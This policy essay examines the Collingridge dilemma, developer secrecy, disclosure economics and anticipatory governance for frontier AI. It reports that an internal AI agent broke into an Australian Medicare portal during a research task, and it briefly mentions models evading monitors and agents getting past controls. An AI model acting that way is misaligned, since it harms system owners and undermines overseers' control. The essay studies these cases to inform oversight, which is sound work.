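# Can societies steer frontier AI early when developers keep key information secret?

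## The problem of early control, and what AI developers keep secret

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not released. A small number of private companies build these models and know far more about them than any government does. Societies can redirect a technology most easily while it is young, so whether they can steer frontier AI early depends on how much they can find out while the models are still new. The companies hold much of the information societies would need.

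A case from 2026 shows the difficulty on a small scale. On 19 June an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The incident happened during "internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so no product launch had given outsiders a reason to look.

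OpenAI itself did not know about the breach for up to eight of those twelve weeks, until its security team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI then knew for at least four weeks while the Australian government did not. More disclosure would have shortened only the second of these delays.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, gave the standard account of the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. A technology is easy to change early on, but its effects are hard to foresee until many people use it, so nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, other technologies, firms and habits have come to depend on it, which Collingridge called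 entrenchment, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in Collingridge's argument, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They add that he was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This vagueness matters for frontier AI because a model can be far along in development, and already in use, before anyone outside the developer has heard of it.

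The assumption about knowledge also needs amending. Collingridge wrote about facts that nobody had yet, but a developer of frontier AI already has some of the relevant facts in its test results, incident logs and plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, separates gaps in the science from information asymmetries, where the developer knows things that those who would oversee it do not. These asymmetries would remain even if researchers filled every gap in the science. Full disclosure would not be enough either, because a company does not know how its next model will affect employment or warfare.

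Collingridge thought some control was possible, though Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his argument. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. He also listed the features of technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least the last two. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, put the cost of a single frontier training run at close to $1 billion. A developer can switch off one model on its own servers in a day, but the data centres remain, as do the investors who expect a return on them. Collingridge saw competition as another obstacle, because rivals race along one path without looking at others. He also thought official secrecy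 helped shield experts' errors from criticism.

### Anticipatory governance

In the 2000s the United States tried to act early on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It required the programme to fund research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, build that research into the work of its nanotechnology centres as far as possible, and hold regular public discussions such as citizens' panels. The concerns listed in the Act include the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

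The National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency, then paid for two university centres on nanotechnology in society. The one at Arizona State University received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010 and made anticipatory governance its guiding idea. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, describes this as a capacity, spread through society, to manage a technology "while such management is still possible". Its three main parts are foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures to prepare for them, without claiming to predict which will occur. Engagement means bringing members of the public into deliberation before the technology's course is fixed, and integration means placing social scientists and ethicists in the laboratory while researchers are still making their choices. Guston argues that the parts depend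 on one another, since citizens need scenarios to discuss and the people in the laboratory need to know what citizens value. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) repeats the definition almost word for word and also addresses the objection that the public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology.

Public money contributed a good deal to this arrangement, though its role went unnoticed. A university laboratory that depended on federal grants had a reason to let a social scientist in, and it published most of its results anyway. The funder had leverage, the practical power to change what a developer does through law, money, contracts, supply or public pressure. By contrast, the companies that build frontier AI raise most of their money privately and choose what to publish.

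### What developers withhold

AI developers keep three kinds of information secret: what their models can do, how they build and run them, and their own intentions.

Of the things developers keep secret, capabilities change fastest. AI Frontiers noted that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it would not release for months. Developers also keep versions of their models that they never release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use in their own research. Testing the public version may therefore reveal little about what the same underlying model can do inside the company.

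Companies publish test results, often many, for the models they release. But Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the companies often leave out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the thirteen companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test material, and a model trained on the test questions will look more capable than it is.

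Process covers training methods and data, computing power, monitoring, and internal deployment. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper apply the term only to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the model too. The second definition is more useful for oversight, because a model sold to the public can run inside the company with wider permissions and fewer safeguards.

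Wan and colleagues score companies' public disclosure out of 100 and find that training data and computing power are among the subjects companies disclose least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is possible for at least one kind of company. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table and see little to gain from reaching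 the top.

Internal deployment is even harder to observe. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. But when a model is used inside the company, as Kwon and Casper point out, outsiders learn about it only if the company decides to share information. The missing information that Charnock and colleagues want from developers includes how long internal models run without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has ever tried to get a model to fool its own monitors.

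Intentions are plans, forecasts and decisions about release. Kwon and Casper quote a public example from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has announced the goals of an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. But a company chooses which goals to announce, and nothing stops it from changing them quietly. Other intentions can be seen only in internal figures. Moving a large part of its computing power from serving customers to running its own research models would be a sign that a developer meant to automate its research, and Charnock and colleagues list this split among the things outsiders should know. Intentions are the most valuable of the three groups for anyone who hopes to act early, because they concern decisions still to come, but they are also the hardest to verify.

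### Why they withhold it

Competition is the most obvious reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues write that details of how a company divides its computing power would reveal its research strategy and could alert rivals to a new training run well before release. A company may also gain more from using a model in-house than from selling access to it. If the model speeds up AI research, the company has little reason to sell that help to its competitors. Selling access also creates a risk of distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

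In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 AI researchers gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, and four expected public release. The interviewees also said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about what one's models can do work against secrecy. A company may also keep a model internal and still disclose a good deal about it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a marked jump in hacking ability.

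The second reason for secrecy is security against theft. AI Frontiers argues that a state trying to catch up with the leading companies would need to steal their internal models, because the public ones are already months old. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. Yet defences still looked modest in 2025. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for frontier AI, the fifth meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers, and Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two. At that level, secrecy may keep information from regulators more effectively than from a determined foreign intelligence service.

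Developers also fear misuse. An exact account of how a company monitors its models would help an attacker evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues add that it could also help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, to evade it. Disclosure might also speed up the race between developers, because if one company revealed a large shift of computing power towards automated research, its rivals could feel obliged to follow.

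These are mostly reasons not to tell the public. They are much weaker reasons not to tell a regulator or an auditor in confidence, although each additional holder of a secret is one more place it could be stolen from. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public high-level summaries and sharing sensitive detail with trusted outsiders through secure channels. But a company that lets its models work for long stretches with little human review may still prefer that nobody know, especially the regulator, and Charnock and colleagues concede that redaction cannot remove this worry.

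### Why a gap of months matters

According to AI Frontiers, each of the models behind the major AI products spends months inside its company before release. That delay matters more than it would in a slower-moving industry because the tools of AI research are improving too. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. By April 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic had reported that staff using a preview version of Mythos became on average four times as productive. In August 2025 AI Frontiers reported an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of software task an AI system could complete was doubling about every seven months. Even at that rate, a developer that held a model back for six months would by release day be using a successor able to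 handle tasks roughly 1.8 times as long, while the public debated the older model.

Developers also do much of the work on the next model in the months before a release. Amodei has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment comes before and affects everything the public later sees, so a flaw or a bad decision at that stage can pass into later models before any outsider has examined the first one. The people who need to prepare for a new model could use the same months to do so, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, if they knew what was coming.

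Several mechanisms are meant to reveal such knowledge sooner, including scenario exercises, reporting laws and assessors who work inside the companies. For each, it matters what people learn, who learns it, how early they learn it relative to the decisions they might want to change, and what they can do once they know. In the Australian case, a government agency learned of a security flaw in its website twelve weeks after an AI agent had exploited it. The agency could repair the website but had no say in how OpenAI trained or supervised its agents. The dedicated AI safety law that the Australian government now wants will not come before 2027.

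## How information and leverage trade off

The Collingridge dilemma doesn't settle whether a government should act early or wait. That depends on the downsides of each, how good the government's information is, and whether it can act on that information.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of turning out harmful. A government can prevent the harm by restricting the technology early, at a loss of 10, mostly in missed benefits. Or it can wait until harm is evident and restrict the technology then, at a loss of 60, which includes the harm itself and the expense of unwinding whatever has come to depend on the technology. If the technology is harmless and the government leaves it alone, the loss is zero. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for AI.

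A government with no further information can restrict the technology and lose 10, or wait. If it waits, it loses 60 one time in ten, an average of 6. Waiting is the better choice here, so a government that waits is not necessarily complacent. With a perfect early signal, the government would restrict only the harmful technologies and lose 10 one time in ten, an average of 1.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80 percent of harmful technologies and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. The expected cost then has three parts:

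- harmful and caught: 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8
- harmful and missed: 0.1 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.2
- harmless but flagged: 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9

The total loss is 2.9, less than half the loss from waiting, even though more than half of the alarms are false. Out of 100 technologies, the tests would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 9.

Now suppose the developer runs the tests and decides which results to pass on, and the government hears about only 30 percent of the harmful cases. False alarms stay the same. The expected cost rises to 5.4, which is barely better than waiting. Selective disclosure cuts the tests' value to the government from 3.1 to 0.6, a loss of about four fifths.

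This analysis assumes that the government can act early. If it lacks the legal power, staff or political support to do so, its average loss is 6 whatever it learns, so even a perfect signal is worth nothing. A government with wide powers and no information has the same average loss. If the government has an even chance of being able to act, the signal is worth half as much as when it can certainly act.

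The comparison depends on how quickly a technology spreads. When it spreads faster, more harm and dependence build up before anyone has clear evidence, and a higher late cost can represent this. The table gives the expected costs for late costs of 60 and 150.

| What the government does | Late cost 60 | Late cost 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts early without information | 10 | 10 |
| Waits for evident harm | 6 | 15 |
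| Follows a perfect early signal | 1 | 1 |
| Follows a good signal (catches 80%) | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Follows a selectively disclosed signal (catches 30%) | 5.4 | 11.7 |

Blind restriction now beats waiting, as it does whenever the late cost is above 100. The good signal saves 5.3 compared with the best the government could do without it, up from 3.1. The selectively disclosed signal has become useless, because a government that followed it would lose 11.7, while one that ignored it and restricted everything would lose 10. This should worry developers too. Selective disclosure lets them avoid restrictions while late costs are modest, but once late costs are high enough, it gives a sensible government a reason to restrict harmless technologies along with the harmful ones.

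### Why developers do not simply disclose

Selective disclosure does so much damage in the illustration because the government takes silence as good news. A more suspicious government would treat it as a warning, and in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, such suspicion alone would lead to full disclosure.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses "games of persuasion", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a buyer or a regulator. The firm may withhold data but cannot lie about them. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator does best to assume that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

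Economists call this process unravelling. In a simple example, five developers have tested their models for safety and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is safest. If they all keep quiet, a regulator who knows the spread of scores will treat each developer as a 3, the average. The developers with 4 and 5 therefore publish. The regulator then treats each silent developer as a 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. That lowers the average of the silent developers to 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes too. Only the developer with 1 is still silent, and the regulator can infer its score.

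The process can fail because outsiders do not know whether the firm has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers hold back even facts whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, because an informed manager with bad news can pass for an uninformed one. Suppose that each of the five developers has an even chance of having run the test. The regulator has to allow that a silent developer may be untested, with an average score of 3, or may be hiding a low score. A silent developer's expected score is then about 2.6, so developers that know they scored 1 or 2 stay silent and look better than they are.

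This describes frontier AI fairly well, because outsiders often cannot tell which tests a developer has run. A developer can also conceal how much evidence it has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trader with a long record of poor returns who pretends to have a shorter record. Similarly, a developer could run forty tests and publish only the ten that went well. Requiring every developer to run a named test would help even before anyone saw the results, because no developer could then plausibly claim to have none.

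Disclosure can also harm the firm that makes it. A 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia includes a cost of disclosure, which economists often interpret as the advantage that the information gives to rivals. If publishing cost each of the five developers the equivalent of a little over one point, the unravelling would stop once those with 4 and 5 had published. The developer with 3 would be left with less than 2 if it published, but would get 2 by staying silent. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from silence alone whether a developer had a dangerous model or a respectable one and a trade secret to protect.

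Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, showed that the two explanations are special cases of one theory. Each firm has a value *x* and a private cost of disclosure *c*, which outsiders cannot see. It discloses when *x* − *c* is at least *P*, the value that outsiders assign to a silent firm, and *P* must equal the average value of the firms that do stay silent:

*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

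If the disclosure cost is the same for every firm, this is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero for some firms and infinite for the rest, this is Dye's, since a firm facing an infinite cost never discloses, just like a firm with no information. The theory also shows that costly disclosure need not lead to any concealment, contrary to a common belief. When very bad outcomes are frequent enough, silence looks so bad that firms will disclose even at a high cost. Bertomeu and colleagues then fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the older models cannot explain.

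In these models, companies disclose because investors mark down the shares of a silent company and buyers refuse to pay it full price. A safety regulator that cannot delay a release or impose a condition has no equivalent penalty, however suspicious it is, so the prospect of disaster alone would not push AI developers towards disclosure in the same way. Unravelling therefore needs leverage as well as scepticism, and a government that waits for information before acquiring powers may get neither.

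People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders revealed the information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were too trusting when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Officials who oversee frontier AI may get little feedback of this kind, because there are few developers and the harms that matter most are rare.

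Punishing concealment can backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) recounts a 2017 result of Dye's in which larger damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. Investors who expect compensation if a seller has concealed something become less cautious about silence, which makes silence more attractive to the seller. In a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, which adds a reputational penalty, firms with the worst news disclose it, while those with moderately bad news still hide it. Dye's result depends on investors receiving the damages. A fine paid to the state gives them no reason to be less cautious, so it should be a safer tool for AI regulators than compensation. Voluntary reporting schemes, which governments tried for nanomaterials, test how much firms will disclose without any penalty.

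### The advantage firms would have to give up

Verrecchia's model treats the loss to rivals as a cost of disclosure. The Dutch philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens think the problem is more fundamental, because companies innovate in order to profit from knowing something that others do not. They criticize responsible innovation, a European policy idea that, like anticipatory governance, asks innovators to involve outsiders from the start. One influential definition calls it a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and society become responsive to each other.

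Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, call the demand for transparency "highly naive". An entrepreneur profits by seeing an opportunity that others have missed or by creating knowledge that they lack, so asking a firm to remove the information asymmetry means asking it to give up the source of its profit. Firms even have a reason to widen the gap, since outsiders who cannot check a claim may invest in, or politically support, a product that does not yet do what its maker says. Blok and Lemmens also doubt that responsibility can be shared. Investors bear the financial risk and make the investment decision alone. A campaigning organisation that helps steer a product may share the blame if the product turns out badly, and it loses its freedom to criticise. Outside assessors who depend on AI companies for access face a similar difficulty.

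They add that most research on responsible innovation had studied academic laboratories, although most innovation takes place in companies. This is a serious objection to applying methods from publicly funded nanotechnology to frontier AI.

Some replies come from research on innovation in firms, and Blok and Lemmens cite several of them. In his work on open innovation, Henry Chesbrough treats exchange with outsiders as a source of competitive advantage, since few firms have everything they need to innovate alone. Companies that collaborate often protect their intellectual property and share the rest. Investors also care whether society will accept a product, which gives firms some reason to involve critics early. Blok and Lemmens accept much of this but point out that alliances shift the information asymmetry without removing it, because partners who share knowledge gain an advantage over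 everyone outside. Similarly, AI developers could share safety findings with one another and leave the public no better informed.

The strongest reply to Blok and Lemmens is that their argument applies only to information that earns a firm money because others lack it, such as a training method. A rival could do little with the number of times an internal agent got past its controls, and a firm would hide that number out of embarrassment or fear of regulation. Their argument also concerns disclosure to stakeholders at large, so most of it would not apply to confidential reports to a regulator. It is stronger against schemes that depend on a company's goodwill than against schemes that compel disclosure.

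### Who should receive the information

Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) observe in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that researchers have studied whether, what and how firms disclose, but have neglected the question of whom they disclose to. For AI, the audience matters because the same fact can help a regulator and provoke a competitor.

The clearest argument for this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there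 is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater chance of disaster if it wins. With *n* teams and an enmity of *e*, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the result is complete safety and no risk of disaster. With the same values, the risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

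Teams that know more can better judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, however capable both teams are.

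Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill counts for little. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when both capabilities are public. The risk is lowest, at 50 percent, when neither team knows either capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and so harder to reach agreements that might end a race.

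This simple model assumes one race with one winner and no outside intervention. It covers only knowledge of capabilities, so it gives no reason to think that sharing a method for preventing accidents would raise the danger. Its case of complete ignorance is also very different from an industry whose members publish test scores. The lesson for disclosure is that a close race is dangerous when the competitors know it is close. A regulator could learn this without making any team cut corners, and could use it to restrain the leader and the runner-up together. This is a reason to send figures on unreleased capabilities to a government before rivals see them, provided the government can keep them secret.

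### Three responses to the dilemma

Collingridge, who preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, later called his approach intelligent trial and error. It involves keeping decision-making decentralised, changing things in manageable steps and organising the whole process so that people learn quickly at low cost. In the illustration, this lowers the late cost. If the late cost falls from 60 to 30, waiting costs 3 on average and following the good signal costs 2.3, so the signal is worth only 0.7. A society that can correct its mistakes easily needs to know less in advance, which makes correctability attractive when developers keep secrets.

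For AI, a policy of small, reversible steps would favour gradual release on the developer's own servers, contracts that let customers change supplier, and human staff who can take over if a system is withdrawn. The policy helps less where a step cannot be undone. For example, if another state steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no regulator can take the model back. Competition also discourages small steps, because a firm that takes them may lose to one that does not.

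Precaution means acting before the evidence is in and accepting the drawbacks. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until its promoters prove it safe. This corresponds to blind restriction in the illustration, which is the wrong choice when the late cost is 60 and the right one when it is 150. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is milder, stating only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The European Union also takes a milder approach, weighing the costs of acting against those of failing to act.

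Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, reject the strict form because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) also respond to the argument that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They argue that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped. The second point can also change the result of the illustration. If half of the harm would arrive from abroad regardless, then at a late cost of 150, blind restriction costs 17.5 (the original 10, plus half of 15), and waiting, which costs 15, is better again. This point is weaker against restrictions that several countries adopt together.

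Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They reason that AI might bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at the companies and a large effort to hire experts. They think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on this, since even a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money.

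They also want rules that officials can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

The illustration supports much of this. A government that cannot act early loses 6 on average in the slow case, where the loss from acting late is lower, and 15 in the fast case, where it is higher. With the good signal and the ability to act on it, the average losses fall to 2.9 and 4.7. Capacity and information together reduce the average loss by 3.1 in the slow case and 10.3 in the fast one, so the argument for preparing gets stronger as AI speeds up.

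Winter and Bullock are less fair to anticipatory governance, which they describe as optimism about regulators' ability to predict technology. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But the approach, as Guston describes it, does not rest on prediction and is close to what they propose, though it involves more public deliberation and less hiring.

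A larger difficulty is that Winter and Bullock's programme does more to increase what governments know than what they can do. They answer the worry that regulators will look for reasons to use new tools by saying that their measures are not "weighty substantive authorities". They deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could turn such powers against companies that displease it. That is a good reason, but without those powers a government that receives an early signal depends on new legislation to act on it, and by their count the United States Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If a law takes a year and the decisive months come before a model's release, the government again has a good signal and no way to use it.

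Rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met could close part of this gap, and Winter and Bullock mention them favourably. The legislature would debate the power in advance, but officials could not use it until then. Someone must decide beforehand what finding would be serious enough, and policy proposals seldom specify this. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals from industry, academia, civil society and government, but left out the question of when to govern because the proposals so rarely discussed the order in which measures should come.

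## Foresight and public deliberation without inside knowledge

If a rule takes effect only when a specified finding is made, people need to have considered that finding beforehand. Outsiders can use foresight and public engagement to do this without a developer's permission. When these methods were applied to nanotechnology, though, outsiders could read much of the research.

### Real-time technology assessment

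From 1974 to 1995, the United States Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment. Offices like this usually started work once an issue had become political, and they had little contact with laboratories. They could advise society on how to cope with a technology but did little to shape it. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) proposed assessing a technology while researchers were still deciding what to make.

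Their method combines four kinds of work. Researchers use historical case studies to examine how people responded to similar technologies, such as genetically modified organisms. They map which laboratories are doing what by searching the published literature and interviewing scientists. They track public attitudes through surveys and media analysis, and they work through scenarios with members of the public.

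One of their examples is a tiny porous crystal that could float in polluted air and trap the pollutants. For such a crystal, the scenario work would go roughly like this:

1. Social scientists visit the laboratory, read its publications, interview its staff and write a first scenario of the crystal's effects.
2. The researchers discuss it with members of the public, who might ask what happens when people breathe the crystals in. Together they produce alternative scenarios.
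3. The researchers take the alternatives back to their colleagues and may choose different research questions or applications.
4. The public participants learn about the research and its possible uses.
5. Both groups record what they did, in interviews, surveys or diaries.
6. The social scientists check whether the technology is developing along one of the alternative lines instead of the original one.

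The last step makes the method testable, because Guston and Sarewitz hypothesize that deliberation will change what researchers decide. They do not claim to predict anything. They point out that building codes and emergency plans reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far in advance. They recommend small decisions followed by close observation, which requires "significant capabilities in monitoring the system being managed". That requirement is hard to meet with frontier AI, because a company can refuse the visit in step 1 and the publications may leave out whatever matters most.

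The nanotechnology centre at Arizona State University put much of this into practice. Its staff wrote short scenes of possible futures from the scientific literature, asked nanotechnology researchers to remove technical errors, and distributed the scenes for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. The centre also held three scenario workshops. One involved a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease from a little blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appeared. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards, though this is the centre's own account and the laboratory was a willing partner.

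### Asking the public

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the national academies for science and engineering, to examine nanotechnology's risks and its ethical and social implications. It feared repeating the failure of a 2003 national debate on genetically modified crops, which had attracted many people whose minds were already made up.

Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, describe the year-long inquiry and report interviews with 24 people with an interest in it. The working group included specialists in ethics, social science, consumer protection and the environment as well as scientists and engineers. It called for written evidence, held sessions with industry, regulators and campaigners, and published the evidence online.

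The inquiry also commissioned a survey and two public workshops. Few people knew what nanotechnology was, so the workshop organisers explained it, presented scenarios and had a scientist there to answer questions. Survey respondents who could define nanotechnology were fairly positive about it. Workshop participants were enthusiastic about its benefits but worried about long-term risks and about control of the technology.

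The academies' July 2004 report on nanotechnology made 21 recommendations on regulation, safety, social and ethical issues, and public dialogue. The government agreed in early 2005 to the recommendation for well-funded dialogue, but its response did not use the word "upstream", the academies' term for engagement before the important decisions. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon finished their interviews in January 2005, too early to judge the effect on policy. By then the inquiry had drawn in some campaigners, including the National Consumer Council, which had not looked at nanotechnology before. One interviewee from a civil society group saw "absolutely no evidence" that anyone in serious authority intended to change course in response to dialogue. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon also warn that officials who once blamed opposition on public ignorance might now blame it on a lack of dialogue.

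In spring 2008 the Arizona centre organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which Guston calls the most ambitious American exercise of its kind on nanotechnology. Lay citizens in six places across the country, chosen to be representative, discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement, partly online. The model was the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people studies a briefing, questions experts and writes a report. Guston concludes that ordinary people can make discerning judgments about an emerging technology, though he acknowledges reasonable concerns about the online sessions and about how much the process demands of citizens. He bases his case for the forum on the quality of those judgments, not on any decision it changed. The much smaller workshop on disease detection did change a decision, probably because the decision-makers attended.

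### The objection that foresight treats speculation as fact

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has argued since 2007 that such exercises turn speculation into something like fact. Someone supposes that a technology exists and asks what would follow, and soon people are discussing the consequences as if the technology were on its way.

Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* distinguishes two kinds of preparation. Firefighters who train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station are preparing for something that could happen in the world as it is. A committee that debates privacy rules for mind-reading machines has to assume a series of scientific breakthroughs and guess at the values of a society that has grown used to the machines. Nordmann thinks nobody can know these things, and that judging such a society by present values is paternalistic. Trying too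 hard to anticipate the future can also make assessors miss developments already under way. Fracking, an old idea, surprised energy experts who were watching for the latest breakthroughs.

Guston replies that foresight prepares people for several possible futures without predicting any of them. He has also warned that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate its injustices. The disease-detection workshop supports him, since whether or not the scenarios came true, the researchers could learn from them. The hurricane comparison is less helpful to him because hurricanes have struck many times before, and Nordmann accepts preparing for events of that kind.

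Nordmann wants assessors to examine the promises that researchers make and ask whether the promised world is desirable, however likely it is. He can recommend this because, he says, programmes for the future are "all on the table", in roadmaps, reports and grant proposals. Frontier AI developers disclose much less. Their secrecy also blurs his distinction between the present world and an imagined one, because outsiders who try to foresee AI's future must partly guess at its present. In the spring of 2026, an outsider who described a sudden acceleration in the first stage of OpenAI's training would have been speculating, while OpenAI had the measurements.

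In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Lazar (2025) tries to establish how far ahead we can sensibly look. Lazar concedes that past predictions have a poor record. Writers once expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers and, more recently, AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. They based these predictions on the technology without considering how people and institutions would respond.

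Lazar still thinks anticipation is worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries may reach users quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and someone can influence them. A software update can give billions of people access to a new AI model, which leaves little time to react. Lazar's example of success is algorithmic discrimination, where researchers warned of bias early and the harm has so far been smaller than their warnings suggested. It is hard to verify that the warnings helped, because the harm would also have been smaller than predicted if they had exaggerated it.

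Lazar would confine the exercise to a "technological horizon", meaning the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. The exercise would assume AI systems that are plausible extensions of existing ones and a society roughly like today's. People would then ask which features of a system would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, AI agents that act for their users will arrive in an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they are likely to concentrate power further, though this is not a forecast that the platforms will win.

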